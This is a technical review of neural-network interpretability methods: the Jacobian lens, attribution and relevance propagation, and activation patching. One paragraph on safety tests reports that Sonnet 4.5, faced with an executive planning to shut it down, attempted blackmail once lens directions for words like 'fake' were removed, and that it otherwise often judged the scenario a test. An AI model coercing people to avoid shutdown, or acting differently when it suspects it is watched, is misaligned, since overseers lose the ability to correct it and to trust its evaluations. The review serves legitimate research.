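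The lens can miss information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with a fixed line length and broke its own lines in about the right place. This requires tracking the number of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. So if a concept is missing from the readout, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

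### Why an average of derivatives works

Each Jacobian describes small changes around one activation, and the average of many may not resemble any of them, so it is not obvious that the average is meaningful. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains what the average preserves, using ideas from the study of how small disturbances grow in dynamical systems.

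Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from one position to the position $\tau$ tokens later. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they define three quantities:

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}.$$

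The first is the average size of the effect that a small push along $v$ has on the final layer. The second measures whether that effect stays the same from one token position to the next, and the third whether it is the same in different contexts. Both run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the three gives

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

so the lens gives most weight to directions whose effects are large and consistent in both ways.

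In the two-dimensional example, $a$ is 1 throughout. When half of the contexts reverse the rotation, $\rho_c$ is 0, and when a quarter do, it is ½. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process many features differently. The topic of a document should have a high $\rho_\tau$ because it stays relevant for many tokens, while the type of the current word should have a low one.

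The formula holds for any collection of Jacobians, so no experiment could contradict it. Ostrow and colleagues therefore tested whether the lens's strongest directions score well on each factor separately. In four open language models, all three factors declined steadily from the strongest lens directions to the weakest, and lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. Lens directions had less of an advantage in the size of their effect, and in Qwen3-14B the directions of greatest variance matched them from about the fifth onwards.

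The theory also explains why the J-space can cover so little variance, since variance doesn't appear in the formula. If one coordinate has a variance of 100 but no later layer uses it, and another has a variance of 1 but affects every output, the lens leaves out the first, even though it holds 99% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues also found that MLP layers amplify lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and took this as a sign of a workspace. But a method that favours growing effects would tend to find such directions even without a workspace. Ostrow and colleagues are agnostic about whether the model has one.

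They reject a rival explanation by Yan and colleagues, who treat the average Jacobian as roughly the best linear predictor of the output from the activation. That argument relies on a theorem about Gaussian variables, but activations with a few enormous coordinates are far from Gaussian.

The theory also suggests new lenses. Multiplying each $K_{c,\tau}$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging picks out effects that vary across tokens at frequency $\omega$. With $\omega = \pi$, for example, an effect that changes sign at every token would add up instead of cancelling. Ostrow and colleagues have demonstrated this selectivity only on a toy problem.

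### Criticisms and replications

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on its global workspace paper, including Dehaene, Naccache and Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens does. Nanda takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

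Nanda's team reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 sequences. One result was weaker than in Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer. In Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Barez and colleagues point out that a reader who sees "photo" can't tell whether it is part of "photoperiodism". The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues have derived directions for longer phrases, and they expect others to improve these directions.

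The model's vocabulary can greatly affect what the readout shows. Qwen has many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for whole phrases. Nanda's team found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from them made it worse at working out the context. These results are preliminary, but an English vocabulary would probably have hidden the pattern.

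The readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of the network. In Sonnet 4.5, they are legible from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and after that they mostly show the next token. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or the average derivative may be a poor approximation so far from the output.

One experiment suggests that the boundary is partly real. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it switched abruptly at a threshold in the mixture. They measured this without the lens, so the lens alone can't explain the change at that depth, although early layers could still hold content that the lens can't read. *U-Space* (2026) mentions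 the R-Lens, a variant that changes the backward pass so that errors accumulate less and early layers become easier to read.

Nanda also questions where the improvement over the logit lens comes from. In Anthropic's tests, a version of the Jacobian lens that counts effects only at the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the gain comes from counting future tokens. Nanda illustrates this with the name "Michael Jordan". The model probably retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads the name, but "basketball" is rarely the next word and often comes a few words later, so a lens that counts later positions is more likely to find it.

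This weakens the claim that the lens's main advantage is correcting for drift, though it doesn't make the lens less useful. Gurnee and colleagues reply that even the single-position version gives visibly better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their scores may understate this advantage because they use the best layer, and an intermediate concept often remains readable in late layers where the logit lens also works.

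The strongest negative result for the Jacobian lens comes from an independent test on GPT-2, which compared how highly it and the logit lens ranked the token that the model itself predicted. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also better at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved its typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens.

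Next-token prediction, the first of these measurements, is a poor test of the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens was the worst of the three at this task, and they attribute this to its purpose. The result for future tokens is stronger evidence against the lens, since those are what it is meant to capture. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, the larger of the two models had only 355 million parameters, and the test didn't cover unstated intermediate concepts.

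Two other comparisons favour the Jacobian lens, though one only narrowly. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports that it beat the logit lens on all six of Anthropic's prompt sets. On misspelled words, it scored 0.781 and the logit lens scored 0.432. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts where the correct answer was among the top ten internal readings of the Italian model Minerva-7B, but the model did not give it. The Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. The logit lens ranked the answer between 17th and 21st on the four prompts it missed, so a looser threshold would have caught them.

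Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends using it to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means. Anthropic's own safety tests illustrate why this is difficult. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. When the researchers deleted the directions for such words, the share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model may have stopped suspecting a test, but Nanda notes that the deletion also makes those words harder to write, and a response that never mentions a test may develop differently for that reason alone.

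### Lens directions in language and vision models

If capable models converge on similar representations, they may also respond similarly to changes in those representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested this on 45 open models by comparing the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to the same words.

Across 23 language models from five families, the debiased CKA between these lens directions rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 late in the network. Shuffling the words gave 0.002. Comparing the rows of $W_U$ directly gave 0.64, so much of the agreement comes from the readout itself. Ordinary activations scored 0.76, about the same as the lens directions.

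Murphy and Brostow then looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's directions into another's. They fitted it on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared each translated direction's effects on other words with those of the receiving model's own direction. In late layers the rank correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate.

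The same approach worked between language and vision models. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. When they added the result to the part of the activations that represents a photograph of a dog, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant. When the picture showed two dogs side by side, they could change the answer for just one half of it. This succeeded in 92% of tests across four language models and 24 pairs of objects.

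They also steered the image generator SDXL and image classifiers trained without text. The table compares the rotation with the best linear map and with the receiving model's own direction. For classifiers, the measure is how much the target class's score rises relative to the other classes.

| Receiving model | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, whole image | reports the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
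| SDXL | draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Image classifiers | rise in target score (nats) | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |

The result for classifiers is the most surprising, because they were trained without text, but it is the least precise. About two thirds of the rise was shared with closely related classes, and the target class ranked above all of them in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

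Rotations fitted on ordinary activations did nearly as well as the lens on SDXL (51%) and slightly better on the classifiers. The lens had its clearest advantage on Qwen3-VL. When Murphy and Brostow fitted both on the same 512 words, lens directions succeeded in 80% of tests and activations in 41%.

Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation for why a rotation is nearly enough. These models normalise the activation before each block, so only rotations and uniform scaling leave the computation unchanged, and the angles between directions within each model have a definite meaning. Without normalisation, later layers could undo a stretch, and the angles would be arbitrary. This doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow suspect it is because both learn the same relations between concepts.

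The agreement also seems to depend on a meaningful readout. DINOv2 and its successor have none, so Murphy and Brostow attached trained probes instead. The resulting lens directions matched those of language models no better than directions from networks with random layers did, even though the activations were aligned.

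## Tracing an output back through the layers with gradients and relevance scores

The Jacobian lens averages derivatives over many prompts, so it shows what an activation usually does. To explain one output, researchers use the derivatives for its input alone. On the spider prompt, they might ask how much of the score for 8 comes from the word "webs", and how much passes through the activation at one position in layer 20. They answer such questions with attribution methods, which divide a single number $f(x)$, usually the score of one token or class, among the inputs or a layer's activations.

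### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method multiplies each input by its gradient:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the linear function $f = 3x_1 - x_2$ at $x = (2, 1)$, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 and −1, which add up to the output, 5. The same formula works on activations, where multiplying each coordinate of $h_{\ell,t}$ by its gradient and adding up the results gives a score for position $t$ at layer $\ell$.

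The method fails where a function is flat. If $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$, the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without it. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $\bar x$, which represents the absence of the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

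In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(\bar x)$, a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients needs only inputs, outputs and gradients, so it doesn't depend on the model's architecture. But it has to evaluate the gradient at many points along a path from a baseline to the input, and the result depends on the baseline. A black image is a plausible baseline for a photograph, but text has no obvious equivalent. For text, most points on the path are also mixtures of word vectors that never occurred in training.

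### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output one layer at a time. It starts with the output score as the total relevance and passes it backwards. The conservation rule says that the total must stay the same at every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell)}.$$

In a linear layer, neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, and each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

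$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A nonlinear function with one input and one output passes its relevance straight through.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that this procedure gives exactly the same result as gradient times input in a network of linear layers and ReLUs without biases. LRP differs from the simpler method when a network has other components, and researchers must then choose a rule for each.

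### The trouble with multiplication

Many current networks multiply two computed values in a gate. Suppose $y = a \times b$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The gradient of $y$ is 3 with respect to $a$ and 2 with respect to $b$, so gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor. These scores add up to 12, twice the value of $y$.

The error can compound with depth. If three gates are stacked and each gets both of its factors from the gate before it, the total is eight times the output. Skip connections make the inflation less regular in real networks.

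Splitting the relevance equally gives 3 to each factor and restores the total. A convenient way to do this is to treat half of the product as a constant:

$$y = \tfrac12\,ab + \tfrac12\,[ab]_{\text{const}}.$$

The output is still 6, but the gradients are now 1.5 and 1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same split without a special rule. But conservation alone doesn't require an equal split, since treating $a$ as a constant gives all 6 units to $b$ and the total is still correct.

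Normalisation makes gradient-times-input attributions add up to almost zero, because doubling an activation vector doesn't change the result of dividing it by its own length. The usual fix is to treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient.

### Rules for attention

In attention, each output is a sum of products of an attention weight and a value, $O_{tp} = \sum_i A_{ti}V_{ip}$. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the relevance of every such product equally. The weight $A_{ti}$ receives

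$$R_{A_{ti}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ti}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{tp} + \varepsilon}\,R_{O_{tp}},$$

and the values receive the other half. The 2 in the denominator is the same repair as for the gate.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax that produced them from the query–key scores $z_i$:

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Bigl(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_j R_{A_j}\Bigr).$$

This step deliberately does not strictly conserve relevance, because the softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$ even when every score is zero, and that weight should not be attributed to any score. The method then splits the remaining relevance equally between queries and keys.

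CP-LRP, an earlier method from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. Like the replacement models built from cross-layer transcoders, it therefore doesn't explain why the model attended to particular positions.

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing parts of the input in order of relevance. If the scores are right, the model's confidence should fall quickly when the most relevant parts are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. The first three columns below show the area between these two confidence curves, where higher is better. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring token was inside the correct answer to a question about a passage.

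| Method | ViT-B-16, images | Llama 2-7B, film reviews | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

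The new attention rules explain little of AttnLRP's large gain on images. For images, AttnLRP used the $\gamma$-rule, a variant for linear layers that reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same variant. The attention rules seem to matter more on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap there to the expert layers, where the router adds another softmax and the outputs go through further multiplications.

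LRP also scores everything between input and output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used an early version to rank attention heads, stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to look for the neurons that led Phi-1.5, a small language model, to output "Arctic" as the place where ice bears live. One of the most relevant, in layer 17, responded to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the result doesn't show how much the first one contributed.

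### Rules for state-space models

Mamba has no softmax attention, but it uses multiplication throughout. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from gradient times input and identifies three components where this method breaks conservation.

- The activation function is $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. They treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
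- The matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ in the state update depend on the input that they multiply. They treat all three as constants.
- Each block multiplies the state-space output by a gate, which doubles the relevance as in the example above. They treat half of the product as a constant.

After these changes, multiplying the input by the gradient from an ordinary backward pass gives the relevance scores. They add up to roughly the output, apart from what the biases in the linear and convolution layers absorb.

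The table shows the area between the removal curves for Vim-S, a Mamba model that classifies ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.22 |
| Attention rollout, adapted to Mamba | 2.43 |
| LRP with a rule for normalisation only | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP without the rule for the state update | 0.14 |
| MambaLRP without the rule for the gate | 4.02 |
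| MambaLRP without the rule for the activation function | 4.62 |
| MambaLRP | 4.72 |

The failure at the gate is the easiest to see, but the state update matters far more. Leaving out only the rule for the state update gave a worse score than the simple version, which has none of the three rules, so applying only some of the rules may be worse than applying none.

Freezing $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ also has the drawback that relevance scores leave out a token's influence on them. If a full stop clears the state by setting $A_t$ close to zero, it gets no relevance for doing so, even though removing it could change the output considerably.

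Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the method to study how far back in a long document tokens influence Mamba-130M's continuation. Most of the relevance was on the last few tokens, but some was spread throughout the context. For example, when the model generated "1972" as an album's release date, the relevant tokens included earlier dates in the text.

### Attention maps and attention rollout

Attention weights seem to offer a shortcut, because they state directly how much each position draws on the others. But one layer's weights don't reach back to the input, since earlier layers have already mixed the positions. Attention rollout therefore multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

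$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\,\tilde A^{(\ell-1)}.$$

If the last position gives position 3 a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and position 3 gives position 1 a weight of 0.8 in the first, that route contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Rollout adds up the contributions of all such routes. Implementations usually add the identity matrix to each layer's weights to represent the skip connection.

Rollout leaves out most of the computation. It doesn't include the value vectors, so a token with a high attention weight and a value vector close to zero looks important even though it contributes almost nothing. It also leaves out the MLPs, and it gives the same scores whichever output the researcher wants to explain. It did worse than random scores on Llama 2 in tests by Achtibat and colleagues.

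Rollout also needs attention weights. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, found a way to compute something similar for Mamba. Writing out the state update token by token gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i^\top A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1}B_j.$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how strongly token $j$ affects the layer's output at position $i$. For example, if the state is a single number, with $B = C = 1$ and $A = 0.5$ at every step, the third output is $0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$. This rewriting of the state-space layer is exact for the given input, but the weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

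Each channel has its own matrix, and Vision-Mamba-Tiny has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. To apply rollout, Ali and colleagues average the matrices over the channels, add the identity matrix and multiply the results across layers. Averaging can hide influence, because a weight of 1 in one channel cancels a weight of −1 in another.

The matrix $\alpha$ also covers only the state-space layer. It omits the Mamba block's linear projections, activation functions, gate, and the short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. A gate close to zero can block a token's influence while $\alpha_{ij}$ remains large. A second method from Ali and colleagues partly addresses this by multiplying the averaged matrix by gradients taken after the gate.

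Ali and colleagues compared Mamba with a vision transformer by masking between 10% and 90% of each image and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. With rollout, removing the most relevant pixels first gave 18.8% for Mamba and 20.6% for the transformer, where lower is better. Removing the least relevant first gave 41.9% and 43.5%, where higher is better. They conclude that Mamba's hidden attention is about as useful for explanation as ordinary attention, but caution against using these scores to rank the two architectures, because Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. Within Mamba, relevance propagation is more faithful than hidden attention. MambaLRP scored 4.72 in the ImageNet test, compared with 2.68 for the better of the two hidden-attention methods.

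### Why attribution methods disagree

With three factors, equal splitting can give different scores to the same inputs depending on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, equal splitting assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which then divides into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 8 to each input in both cases.

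They tested this on two small image classifiers with linear attention that shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The two classifiers' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, whereas their integrated gradients scores agreed perfectly.

You, Zeng and colleagues also compared attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, the correlation with these scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for rollout and −0.05 for integrated gradients. The gain from treating attention weights as constants came mainly from the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the correlations for the two LRP methods were almost equal (0.26 and 0.25).

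This reverses the ranking that Achtibat and colleagues found, partly because the tests measure different things. On the same short sentences, AttnLRP had a slightly larger area between the removal curves (0.83 versus 0.79). Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. In the three-factor example, it gives 24 to every input, 72 in all. If "spins" and "webs" were each enough for the model to identify a spider, removing either alone would change nothing, so both would score zero.

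Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some explanations change when the input changes in a way that has no effect on the model, such as a shift. For example, if $f = 3x$ and $x = 2$, gradient times input gives 6. If we add 10 to every input and subtract 30 in the first layer to compensate, the output is still 6, but the attribution becomes $12 \times 3 = 36$.

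### Maps that survive when the weights don't

An attribution map can look convincing while depending very little on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, from the output layer down, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back, failed the test, as did Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. Both gave almost the same map however many layers were randomised, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed as they should.

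The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients are harder to judge. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, the bird in the original image remained visible in both maps, and the absolute values of the scores stayed correlated with the original scores. But the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when the signs were included. The bird's outline survives because both methods multiply by the input.

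This behaviour is arguably reasonable when the baseline is a black image, because a black pixel then matches the baseline and can't have contributed anything, whatever the weights are. On this view, the methods are sound and it is a mistake to judge them by whether the outline looks right. This defence doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a method's output depends on the model's weights. This is weak evidence for the method, since meaningless numbers computed from the weights would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly after randomisation and takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees, but the change alone doesn't establish that.

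### Rules for any network

Every new component needs a relevance rule, and it is easy to overlook a component. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations for transformers left out the MLPs. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods broke conservation of relevance because they ignored positional encoding, which represents word order.

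*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) tries to avoid this by defining rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole components. Deep-learning software already records these operations to compute gradients, but it doesn't record everything LRP needs. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the software discards $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. The paper's program, DynamicLRP, postpones dividing the relevance until it can reconstruct the missing values from elsewhere in the record.

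DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations recorded in 15 models, including Llama, Mamba and the speech model Whisper. On a vision transformer, it matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score of 1.46. But Lee and Millan Arias obtained that score with settings chosen for the model, sending relevance only through the values and skipping the softmax, so someone still has to decide which rules suit each architecture. For Mamba, they measured only coverage.

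Researchers have nevertheless begun to use relevance on large models for more than explanation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules during inference to reduce false statements about images, and *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends them to a model's weights to guide further training. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies RelP to Gemma-4. RelP uses relevance rules to approximate activation patching, and on Gemma-4 it needed the equal split for the MLPs and also for a gate in every layer.

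### Exact linear maps for a single input

Freezing the nonlinear parts of a network can do more than divide up one score. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes the divisors in normalisation, the attention weights and one factor of each gate at their values for a given prompt. What remains is linear, and the model's final activation $y$ is a sum of one matrix per input token times that token's vector:

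$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x)\,x_i.$$

Unlike an ordinary Jacobian, Golden's version reproduces the output in this way, with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ at standard numerical precision, which is essentially rounding error. The method requires layers without biases, as in many open language models. Golden applied it to models as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

The matrices were surprisingly simple. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect. The output directions corresponded to words such as "most", which the model predicted, and the input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin".

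The decomposition is exact only for the prompt that produced it. In the gate example, freezing $a$ at 2 gives the linear function $2b$, which correctly returns 6 when $b = 3$. If another input made $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, the gate would return 20, but the frozen function would return only 8. The matrices therefore don't predict what the model would do if a word changed.

Exactness also doesn't determine which factor should get the credit. Freezing $b$ instead gives $3a$, which also returns 6 but assigns all of it to $a$. Golden freezes the factor that passes through the activation function, so the other factor gets all the credit in every gated MLP. A different choice would reproduce the output just as exactly but could give different matrices.

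## Changing activations to test which layers and paths matter

The spider-to-ant swap and amnesic probing changed activations along directions tied to a particular concept or property. Simpler interventions delete or replace the entire output of a layer, attention head or MLP, so they need no such direction.

### Ablation

Ablation deletes a component's output and measures how the model's predictions change. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. In a network with a residual stream, zero-ablating a layer is the same as skipping it, because the stream passes through unchanged. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs.

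Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose an MLP adds between 4.9 and 5.1 to one coordinate on every input, and later layers rely on a value near 5. Zero ablation shifts the coordinate by about 5 and may ruin the output, while mean ablation removes only the small variation that carries information about the input. A large effect under zero ablation may therefore mean only that later layers depend on a constant.

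### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a related prompt, so it tests a specific difference between the two. On the spider question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the clean prompt, about the animal that spins webs, and save its activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens and a different answer, such as one about the animal that makes honey (a bee, with 6 legs).
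3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and compute everything after it as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards 8, then repeat for other layers and positions.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score for 8 minus the score for 6. Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

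$$\frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 75\%.$$

The scores of different sites don't have to add up to 100%. Replacing the input vectors for "makes honey" with those for "spins webs" restores 100% of the effect, and so does patching the final activation at the last token.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used patching in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* to follow information through short family stories. Each story ended in an incomplete sentence that the model had to complete with the relation between two people, and the corrupted version changed one relation word, such as "brother" to "father". In layers where patching the changed word restores the answer, later tokens still have to get the information from that word. Once patching the last token restores the answer, that token has already collected the information, so the information moves in the layers between these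 two stages.

Each combination of changed word, token and layer needs its own run, so a story with ten relations and 100 tokens would take 32,000 runs on a 32-layer model. Curth and colleagues therefore used at most 30 stories per setting.

### Path patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures the total effect of a site through all later routes. Path patching isolates one route, from a sending component to a receiving one. The researcher changes the sender's output only in the receiver's input, so all other components still receive the original output. This is easy in a residual stream because the receiver's input is a sum, and the researcher can replace just the sender's term.

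Suppose component $a$ outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and component $b$ computes $2a$. The model outputs $a + b$, which is 3 on the clean prompt. Replacing $a$ with its corrupted value everywhere lowers the output to 0. Replacing it only on the direct route to the output gives $0 + 2 = 2$, and replacing it only in the input to $b$ gives $1 + 0 = 1$. Two thirds of the effect of $a$ therefore passes through $b$. In a real network, the effects of separate routes generally don't sum to the total effect.

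There are a great many routes to test. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers but about 32,500 direct connections between its components, going by the figures of Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a gradient. If $m$ is the logit difference, and $h$ and $h^*$ are the clean and corrupted activations at a site, the predicted effect of patching is

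$$(h - h^*)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial h^*}.$$

This takes one forward pass for each prompt and a single backward pass, however many sites there are.

The estimate is poor where the network is strongly curved. For $m = \min(x, 1)$, on which gradient times input also fails, patching $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 2. Researchers therefore usually use attribution patching to choose which sites to actually patch.

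### Skipping and swapping whole layers

None of these interventions requires an attention mechanism, and researchers have also patched activations in Mamba models and skipped layers in models for tabular data. But most of the evidence about depth comes from transformers that process text. Deleting a single layer from these models often has surprisingly little effect. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer made predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

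Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested this more broadly in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens of text, and found that 72 to 95% of prediction accuracy survives. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of these layers seems to matter less than their presence. Changing the first layer, however, was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

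They combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages of inference.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | attention stays local, and deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | builds features from the context | probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
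| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidate next tokens | logit-lens predictions approach the final one, and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | removes features that are no longer needed | neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy. The layer interventions mainly distinguish the first and last layers from the middle ones, so the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling depends on the other measurements. The last stage, sharpening, is also open to dispute, because Curth and colleagues found that on the family stories the logit lens's predictions became more certain through the later layers and then less certain again in the final ones.

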